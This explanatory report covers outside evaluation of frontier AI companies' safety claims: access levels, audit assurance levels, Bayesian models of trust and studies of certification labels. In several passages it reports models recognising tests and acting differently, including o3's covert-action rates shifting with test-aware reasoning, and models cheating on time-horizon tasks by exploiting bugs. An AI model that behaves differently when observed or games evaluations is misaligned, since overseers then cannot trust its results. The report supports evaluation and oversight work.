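# External evaluation access and trust in frontier AI companies' safety claims

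## What outside evaluators can see, and what trust in a safety claim means

In an external evaluation of frontier AI, people outside a company examine its most capable AI models or its evidence about their safety. Evaluators include METR, a non-profit that tests models and reviews companies' risk reports; Apollo Research, a research organisation; and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Such assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims", according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association.

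Whether outside evaluation changes how much people trust a safety claim is a separate question from whether it makes their trust better founded. A well-known evaluator's name on a release page could raise trust even if the evaluator found out very little. Even good evidence from a careful test could leave trust unchanged if nobody outside the field reads it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a general-purpose AI system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier AI company is one that trains such a system or significantly extends one. The contracts between these companies and their evaluators rarely become public (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), so most of what outsiders know about their dealings comes from what the two sides choose to publish.

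### Safety claims and the evidence behind them

A safety claim is a company's statement that a model or a practice is acceptably safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes its claims in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with each new model and describes the model's abilities, its safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing it. A risk report comes out less often, covers all the company's models, and presents the company's evidence and argument for how large the risks are.

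Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with looser and tighter safeguards respectively, contains typical safety claims. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) as "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also concludes that the model falls short of its threshold for automated AI research. A model would reach that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress.

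A reader who wants to check the claim about automated research can follow the argument, and perhaps find a gap in the logic, but has to take most of the premises on Anthropic's word. Anthropic gives most weight to its own staff's experience of working with the model, which nobody outside the company shares. It also relies on internal measures of how fast its research is moving, many of which it removed from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, and on a capability index that it computes from internal benchmark results. It describes the model's weaknesses in general terms and quotes no examples. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests reported in the card.

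Brundage and colleagues see the same difficulty across the industry. Public material rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. More disclosure would help only partly, because some details, such as how a model might assist with a biological weapon, are dangerous to publish, and others mean little to readers without expert training.

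Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found that this recognition shaped a real choice by the model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without such an estimate, it is hard for readers to know how much to discount the model's good results, even with the published 43% figure.

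Outsiders cannot settle the matter by testing the product on sale either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 in 2026, some prompts were refused, and on others Anthropic's filters substituted a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private test questions because Anthropic would keep every prompt for 30 days. The filters are meant to stop misuse, but they also hide the underlying abilities that a risk assessment has to measure.

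### Model, information and time

External evaluators therefore need access that the public does not have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluation access into three aspects: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers). The company can also provide a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, so that the evaluator can tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or refuses to share it. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further, on the evaluator's own data.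 White-box access lets the evaluator see and alter all of the model's internal activity.

The difference matters most for rare behaviour. If a model takes some dangerous action once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who can only sample outputs and has time for 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. The evaluator can use them to estimate the chance of a given output without having to observe it. Log-probabilities can also help a rival work out the model's size and architecture, which is one reason companies hesitate to share them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage much of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and offering the tools through a controlled interface.

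Information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's internal test results, and its safeguards. The least a company can offer about its internal results, for example, is a bare assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller disclosure would include methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

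How much evaluators can do with their access depends on how much time they have. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access may delay a release, and the company may keep changing the model during testing, so that the results no longer apply to the version it sells.

More of one aspect of access does not make up for a lack of another. A hidden backdoor (a trigger that switches on bad behaviour) is very hard to find from a model's outputs alone, even for someone who has all the training data. Extensive internal results are of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read them.

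Charnock and colleagues combine the aspects into three access levels, which they match to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions and chain of thought | Topics in and out of the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
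| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds run-time settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full view and control of internals | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR model access typical of AL1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, the interface that lets outside software query a model, along with the raw chain of thought. For AL2, Charnock and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, design details and known vulnerabilities. There was no real case of AL3 access to a closed model when they wrote in January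 2026. Their evidence for AL3 comes from models whose internals anyone can download. Researchers altered those internals and brought out harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for the companies, though they worked from public descriptions and acknowledge that actual access may differ.

### What has changed since Claude Sonnet 4.5

Charnock and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, as their example of hurried evaluation. They write in one place that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with the model, and in another that external evaluators had one week. Either way, the evaluators had at most a quarter of the 20 business days in AL1.

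A year later, METR (2026) had a longer window of ten business days, with API access to Mythos 5.1 and to the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. It based its assessment primarily on this information and its knowledge of earlier models, and used its own tests as a complement. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked from API access and some company information. Other arrangements extended beyond models about to be released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

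In these cases, evaluators' access to information has grown the most, their time has perhaps doubled, and their access to the model itself remains mostly black-box. The comparison is rough because METR, Apollo Research and AISI look for different things. Ten days is still half the time AL1 requires, but a staff interview and 212 scores go beyond the bare assertions about internal tests that AL1 requires. This suggests that the levels work better as a checklist than as a ranking.

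The improvement also depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times account reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). In 2025, government researchers had received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development.

### Testing a model, reviewing a document, auditing a company

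Outsiders do three different jobs under the general name of evaluation, and each supports a different conclusion.

Testing a model provides evidence about what it can do or tends to do, but the results may need a good deal of interpretation. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement and relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

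A document reviewer asks whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. For its review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, METR read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can catch a weak inference or a test that measures the wrong thing. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods will not catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

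An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. They grade audits by "AI Assurance Levels" from 1 to 4, a scale separate from the access levels above. Auditors rely on what the company supplies at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

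Anthropic wrote in its Mythos 5.1 system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of the risk from automated research. In a footnote to its statement, which Anthropic printed in the same card, METR explained that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think an auditor had confirmed compliance with the threshold. METR was blunter about its GPT-5.6 Sol work, warning readers not to treat it as "robust formal oversight".

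### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a claim. Trustworthiness is a quality of the claim and of whoever makes it. It depends on whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the company would have said so if the evidence had pointed the other way. People can trust a company more or less than it deserves. Calibrated trust is high when a claim is well supported and low when it is not. Brundage and colleagues mean this when they argue that transparency alone cannot produce "well-calibrated trust" in frontier systems.

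Under this definition, a good evaluation will sometimes lower trust. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model was unlikely to automate long research projects fully and reliably. Anyone who had assumed the tests alone could settle the question had reason to become less confident.

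Calibration is harder to check here than in weather forecasting, where one can count how often it rained on the days with a 70% forecast. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Such a year has a probability of 99% if the true annual risk is 1%, and 95% if it is 5%, so it favours the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.04 to 1. People therefore have to judge these claims by the quality of the evidence behind them, and most people cannot see that evidence.

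How much evidence outsiders need depends on what they have to decide. A regulator must decide whether a company is meeting its duties and whether to step in. A business customer must decide whether to use a model, for which tasks, and how much to check its work. An insurer must decide whether to cover the risk and at what price, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether. An investor must judge whether safety failures could ruin the investment. Citizens decide whether to use the products and what rules to support, but they bear some of the risk whatever they decide. A bank may learn most of what it needs from a test of the released product, while a citizen worried about models inside the company may learn almost nothing from the same test.

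### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers can measure trust in a claim by asking people how far they trust it, watching what they do, or looking at how markets react. These methods don't show whether the trust was deserved.

Surveys can include people who will never buy a model or read a system card, and researchers can show an outside evaluation to some respondents and not to others. But respondents have nothing at stake in their answers, which can shift with the wording of the question. Someone who has never heard of METR may just be reporting a general feeling about AI or large companies.

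Behaviour is better evidence of trust when something is at stake, such as when a hospital signs a contract or a firm cuts back its own checks after reading an outside report. But it can still mislead. People use tools they distrust when their employer chose them or the alternatives look no better, and a citizen who lives with the risk may do nothing a researcher could record.

Researchers can use market prices to measure the judgement of people with money to lose. They can compare a company's share price just before and just after an evaluator publishes, or track what insurers charge. But share prices reflect expected profits, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the company's investors. The share price could rise on news that a model is unusually powerful, even if that power also makes the model more dangerous. Other news on the same day can make the effect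 of an evaluation hard to isolate, and a company whose shares are not publicly traded has no daily price to study.

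## Why deeper access should make trust more accurate

The case for giving outside evaluators more access is that they will produce better evidence and that people will have more confidence in safety claims as a result. Some experiments support the first claim, but the second is still only an argument. Charnock et al. and Brundage et al. base their predictions of greater trust on published evaluations, earlier research and the practice of other industries, but neither group measured trust. OpenAI names trust as one of its aims in inviting testers but doesn't report measuring it either. Apollo Research cites experiments on models, which don't measure people's trust.

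Most of these writers also have a stake in the answer. Apollo Research tests models for the leading companies and would be among the first to use deeper access. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a think tank that he writes in *The Launch of AVERI* aims to "envision, enable, and incentivize frontier AI auditing". OpenAI sells the models. These interests are a reason to check how much of the argument follows from the evidence, though they don't make it wrong.

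### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluator can miss a dangerous ability that a model has (a false negative) or overstate one (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues expect more access to reduce both errors.

The clearest evidence on false negatives comes from models that notice they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on its reasoning model o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning partway through a task. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read the replies could not have run this experiment and would have understated the model's tendency to act covertly by almost half.

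Reading a model's reasoning is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic looked for this in its own Claude Mythos Preview by examining the model's activations, the internal signals that pass through the network. It found signs of unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore asks that outside testers get access equivalent to what a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. At present, such testing depends on the companies. Anthropic did the Mythos Preview work itself, and Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation for the work on o3.

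Time and computing power also matter. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which AISI raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported only a lower bound on the model's ability, which readers could easily have mistaken for its limit.

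The same playbook gives an example of a false alarm. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Such a correction takes staff time and full records of what the model did.

These results show that access can change a finding substantially. They do not show how often a company's overall safety claim would turn out to be false, which is harder to establish. Access also does not help an evaluator who designs a poor test, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes in its title.

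### Replication and cherry-picking

A second evaluator can repeat a test only if the same version of the model is still available. Companies update their models often, so Charnock and colleagues want them to give evaluators stable access to a version even after releasing a newer one. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result reflects a mistake in the original test or a change in the model.

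Access to a company's methods also makes selective reporting harder. A company might run a test many times and publish only the most flattering run. It might also test a model only with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around those safeguards). An outsider who can see the number of runs, the settings and the full results might notice these practices, but couldn't detect them from a single summary score.

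### The reasons companies give

OpenAI justifies external testing as a way both to get better evidence and to increase trust. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessments help validate claims, protect against blind spots and make risks more transparent. The company also hopes to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards".

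Its best example concerns gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it, so the company trained versions to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI instead asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is decent evidence that outside review can improve a company's testing, but it doesn't show whether customers or regulators trusted the result more.

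The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts even less weight on trust. It lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming that a company's evaluations are sound, testing its claims by independent methods, and adding skills or staff that the company lacks. Brundage and colleagues add commercial motives. A company that passes a rigorous audit could win contracts from cautious buyers, and the audit might help it show in court that it had taken reasonable care.

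### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outside assessments differ so much in depth that readers need to know how far to trust a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in any conclusion, including an unfavourable one, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are bad.

| Level | Duration and access | Should catch | Can miss | Rough cost |
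|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; use of several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, extensive documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; failure to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
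| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full knowledge of systems, hardware and decisions, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

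At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could also conclude, for instance, that the company had run its internal tests as described and followed its own release procedure.

The higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses what they examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. A firm may have dozens of versions of a model, some with fewer safeguards or wider permissions than the public product, so an accurate clean result for the public product is little evidence about the others. Even for that product, a new tool or a looser filter can make the result obsolete within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list the conditions it depends on and to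 lapse automatically when one of them changes.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if serious investment came soon. One way to provide continuous oversight is to place evaluators inside the company, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of such work in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September.

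### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

A short calculation shows what better detection does to trust. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and three quantities:

- p is the reader's belief, before the test, that the safety claim is true.
- d is the chance that the evaluator detects a problem if the claim is false.
- a is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the evaluator reports a problem although the claim is true.

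A true claim passes with probability 1 − a, and a false one slips through with probability 1 − d. The reader's belief after a pass is therefore the share of all passes that come from true claims:

Belief after a pass = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a safety claim is true (p = 0.7), and the test wrongly fails 5% of true claims (a = 0.05). The probability that the claim is true and passes is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. If the test catches only 40% of false claims (d = 0.4), the probability that the claim is false and passes is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The reader's confidence after a pass should then be 0.665 / 0.845, or 79%. With a stronger test that catches 80% of false claims, 0.18 falls to 0.06, and confidence after a pass rises to 0.665 / 0.725, or 92%. These numbers are illustrative, since d and a are unknown for real safety claims.

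| | Weak test (d = 0.4) | Strong test (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Belief after a pass | 79% | 92% |
| Belief after a failure | 23% | 13% |
| Average belief over passes and failures | 70% | 70% |
| Average belief when the claim is true | 76% | 88% |
| Average belief when the claim is false | 56% | 29% |

With the strong test, the reader has a 72.5% chance of ending up at about 92% and a 27.5% chance of ending up at about 13%. The average is 0.725 × 0.917 + 0.275 × 0.127 = 0.70, which is where the reader began. The same would be true with other numbers, because if rational readers could predict that a test would leave them more confident, they would already have reason to be more confident. They therefore cannot expect honest testing alone to raise their trust.

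The stronger test raises trust in true claims and lowers it in false ones. Average belief in true claims ends only 20 percentage points above average belief in false ones under the weak test, compared with 59 points under the strong test. Deeper access should make trust more accurate in this sense, even though average trust is the same under both tests.

The last two rows of the table may also explain why companies tend to expect outside testing to increase trust. On average, a strong test raises readers' belief from 70% to 88% if the claim is true and lowers it to 29% if the claim is false. A company that knows its claim is true can therefore expect a gain, while one that knows its claim is false has good reason to prefer a weak test or none. A company that only believes its claim is true will also expect a gain, but may not get one.

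Using a single value of d also hides the difference between honest mistakes and concealment. Suppose the 30% chance that the claim is false consists of a 25% chance of honest error and a 5% chance of deliberate concealment, and that the audit catches 80% of errors but, like an audit at AAL-1, no concealment. Belief after a pass is then 87% instead of 92%. The chance of concealment rises slightly, from 5% to 6.5%, because the audit has ruled out most honest errors but no concealment. A pass at the lowest level should therefore give little reassurance to readers who mainly worry that a company is lying.

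### How outside testing could still raise trust

Testing could raise average trust if it made companies behave more safely, so that more of their claims were true. If scrutiny raised p from 70% to 80%, informed readers' average belief would also rise to 80%, and a pass on the strong test would justify 95% confidence. There is some evidence for this. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI have found safety problems before release that the companies then fixed. They also expect companies to invest in safeguards earlier if they know that an outsider will look.

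A company could also respond by preparing for the test without reducing the danger. Then p would stay the same and d would fall, because false claims would pass more often. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to read, keep or train on evaluators' private questions without permission.

A company's willingness to be tested can itself be informative. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) cites work by the economists Grossman and Milgrom on firms that can prove the quality of their products. If buyers assume the worst about firms that stay silent, the firm with the best product will disclose its quality. Buyers then think less of the firms that are still silent, which gives the next best firm a reason to disclose. This continues until only the firms with the worst products stay silent.

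Suppose a reader thinks a company's safety claim is 70% likely to be true, and that 90% of companies with true claims would accept a demanding test, but only 50% of those with false claims would. A company's acceptance should raise the reader's belief to 81% before any result comes in, and a refusal should lower it to 32%. The average across all companies is still 70%, so the trust gained by companies that accept is offset by the trust lost by those that refuse. That may be fair, and it is close to the commercial case for auditing that Brundage and colleagues make. If readers can't tell companies apart, careful companies pay for safety while careless ones make the same claims for less money.

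Volunteering for a test is better evidence that a company's claim is true when false claims are less likely to pass. A company with a false claim has a 60% chance of passing the weak test, so it risks little by volunteering, but it has only a 20% chance of passing the strong test. Refusal is also hard to interpret, because a company may turn an evaluator away to protect its secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

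### When failures stay private

The calculation so far assumes that readers learn of every failure. Suppose that only half of adverse findings reach the public, and that readers cannot distinguish a suppressed failure from a pass. Out of 1,000 claims, 700 are true and 300 are false. The strong test catches 240 of the false claims and passes 60. If half of the 240 failures stay private, another 120 false claims look clean, bringing the total to 180. Of the true claims, 665 pass and another 17.5 on average look clean because their false alarms stay private. A reader who knows about the suppression should therefore give a claim that looks clean a 682.5 / 862.5, or 79%, chance of being true.

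The weak test achieved the same result with full publication, so withholding half of the bad findings cancels the benefit of doubling the detection rate.

A reader who does not know about it will still be 92% confident in the clean report and will trust three times as many false claims as expected. This reader's average belief also rises from 70% to 81%, although no company has become safer. Survey researchers might count that increase as a success for outside evaluation.

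Companies often have the power to block publication of outside evaluations, whether or not they use it. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which require them to get its written approval before publishing research from the work. OpenAI says this is to protect confidential information and check facts, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. The terms are not evidence that OpenAI has blocked an unfavourable finding, but a reader who sees only approved reports cannot estimate how many others there were.

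*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) likewise treats companies' disclosures as "strategic acts by labs whose internal evidence is not fully observable". An overstated claim could harm regulators, buyers and a public that had no part in the contract. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

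More openness about the terms evaluators agree to would help readers judge how much to discount safety claims, even when the findings must stay secret. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on evaluators to disclose how they tested, what they found, how much the company let them see and what terms they agreed to. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, and that companies admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. With several independent evaluators, withholding one report is less likely to hide a problem completely.

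### Security, staff and safeguards

Deeper access carries risks. An evaluator who can study a company's safety filters learns how to get past them. Someone with a version of the model that refuses nothing could use it to plan an attack. An organisation that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues list these risks, along with embarrassment for the company if worrying behaviour becomes public, though everybody else often benefits from that publicity.

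Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to assess the dangers more systematically. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, mostly through three workshops. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, since somebody could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. They rate ordinary querying among the least dangerous, but a rival could still send huge numbers of prompts and train a copy of the model on the answers. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make every kind of access riskier.

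The likelihood of these events is much less clear. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their severity ratings are only indicative. Most of their real examples did not involve evaluators. The closest case is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had given those researchers a copy of the model, which an evaluator working through a controlled interface would not have.

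The safeguards they propose come mostly from ordinary computer security:

- Technical measures include hardware security keys, login details that expire automatically, and secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor where an evaluator can run tests without being able to copy the model.
- Procedural measures include background checks, logs of each session and limits on access to what the evaluation needs.
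- Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and to report any breach.

Not all of this is ready for frontier models. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure enclaves with the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not used commercially. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) would prefer evaluators to work at the company's premises, but thought this was unfeasible at the time.

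Staff may be as scarce as secure technology. Company employees have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each time. Evaluators are also short of people. Many qualified experts own shares in the companies they would examine, and Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly. They hope to recruit people from universities and give them extra training.

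Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already submit to outside tests that no law requires. Today's tests are mostly black-box, so this suggests that companies find black-box testing worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether they would gain from opening up a model's internals. Much of the benefit of deeper access would go to outsiders, while the company would bear most of the burden.

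Confidentiality agreements that protect trade secrets can also keep adverse findings private. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions, so the company would not decide alone which failures the public hears about.

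## What surveys and experiments show about the public

In most experiments, members of the public trust an AI product more when they learn that an outside body has certified it. The size of the effect varies widely between studies and seems to depend on who issued the certificate. Far fewer experiments have tested whether people end up trusting the right products. The research on certification labels has used invented or generic products, such as a hiring tool or a smart fridge, rather than frontier models. Polls show that Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and want independent safety standards, but that does not mean they would trust a company more once somebody had checked it.

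### How much a certification label raises trust

Few people will read an audit report, so researchers have mostly studied labels, which use a logo and a few words to show buyers that an auditor has approved a product. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the census by age and gender. They used a real label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. A digital service must satisfy auditors on 35 criteria to earn the label, covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

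Each survey participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval), and rated how much they would trust the AI in each, from 0 to 100. After reading about the label, they rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. On average, people still trusted labelled AI in high-stakes uses less than unlabelled AI in low-stakes ones.

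Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51 on Hedges' g, which expresses a change in standard deviations, and call these small to medium. The 0.51 matches the 9.1-point rise in high-stakes trust divided by 17.9, the standard deviation of the individual changes. People's original ratings varied more, with a standard deviation of 30.8, and dividing the same rise by that figure gives 0.30.

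A weakness of the design is that everybody saw the label, so there was no comparison group. People who have just read about the merits of a label can guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. The Swiss Digital Initiative gave 2,500 francs towards the cost of the sample but had no part in the design or analysis.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used random assignment to provide the missing comparison group. In the first, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that uses MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to invite for an interview. Half saw a simple label for trustworthy AI and half did not. They then rated their cognitive trust (whether they thought the system competent), affective trust (whether they thought it well-meaning and honest) and intention to use it, all on seven-point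 scales. Among 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, mostly in Germany, the label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points, affective trust by 0.84 and intention to use by 1.10.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people and added a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The simple label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as before, although the product, label and recruitment method were the same. The 95% confidence intervals for the two results (0.52 to 1.38 and 1.75 to 2.36) do not overlap, so the samples probably differed by more than chance. The detailed label raised cognitive trust by 2.63 points.

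The third experiment is the most informative, because its 846 participants came from a panel chosen to resemble the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Its high-stakes products were MyJob and a university admissions system, and its low-stakes products recommended music and television. People who saw the detailed label scored 0.79 points higher on cognitive trust in the product, 0.94 points higher on affective trust and 0.64 points higher on intention to use it than people who did not.

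The table shows each rise as a fraction of the full range of its scale (100 points for Scharowski and colleagues, 6 points for de Almeida and colleagues) so that the results can be compared. Where a study had two measures of trust, the trust column uses cognitive trust.

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in trust | Rise in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 in Switzerland | 7% | 5% |
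| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | The same 302 | 9% | 8% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, simple label | 128, mostly in Germany | 16% | 18% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, simple label, repeated | 232, mostly in Germany | 34% | 37% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, detailed label | The same 232 | 44% | 41% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, detailed label | 846, mostly in the UK | 13% | 11% |

The two samples closest to a general population, in Switzerland and Britain, showed the smallest effects. The British figure may still overstate what a label adds, because the researchers told the comparison group that the product "has not received a certification label". The 13% therefore includes any penalty for lacking a label as well as the reward for having one. This was a sensible way to make sure everyone knew such labels exist, but people shopping for software are rarely told that a product is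 uncertified.

The studies also differ on whether a label's effect depends on the stakes. The Swiss participants' trust rose more for high-stakes uses, whereas de Almeida and colleagues found no detectable difference in their British study. One possible reason is that the Swiss participants already gave low-stakes AI high ratings, about three-quarters of which were above 50, so the label had less room to raise them. If the British result holds for frontier AI, a label would reassure people about as much for high-stakes uses as for low-stakes ones, which would be worrying because a mistaken label does more harm when the stakes are high.

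*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

### Who issues the label

The Swiss survey also asked, as an open question, who should award such a label. Some 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and 5% a company. In the interviews, people wanted auditors with no financial ties to the firms they certified. One interviewee's ideal was an NGO "without any vested interest".

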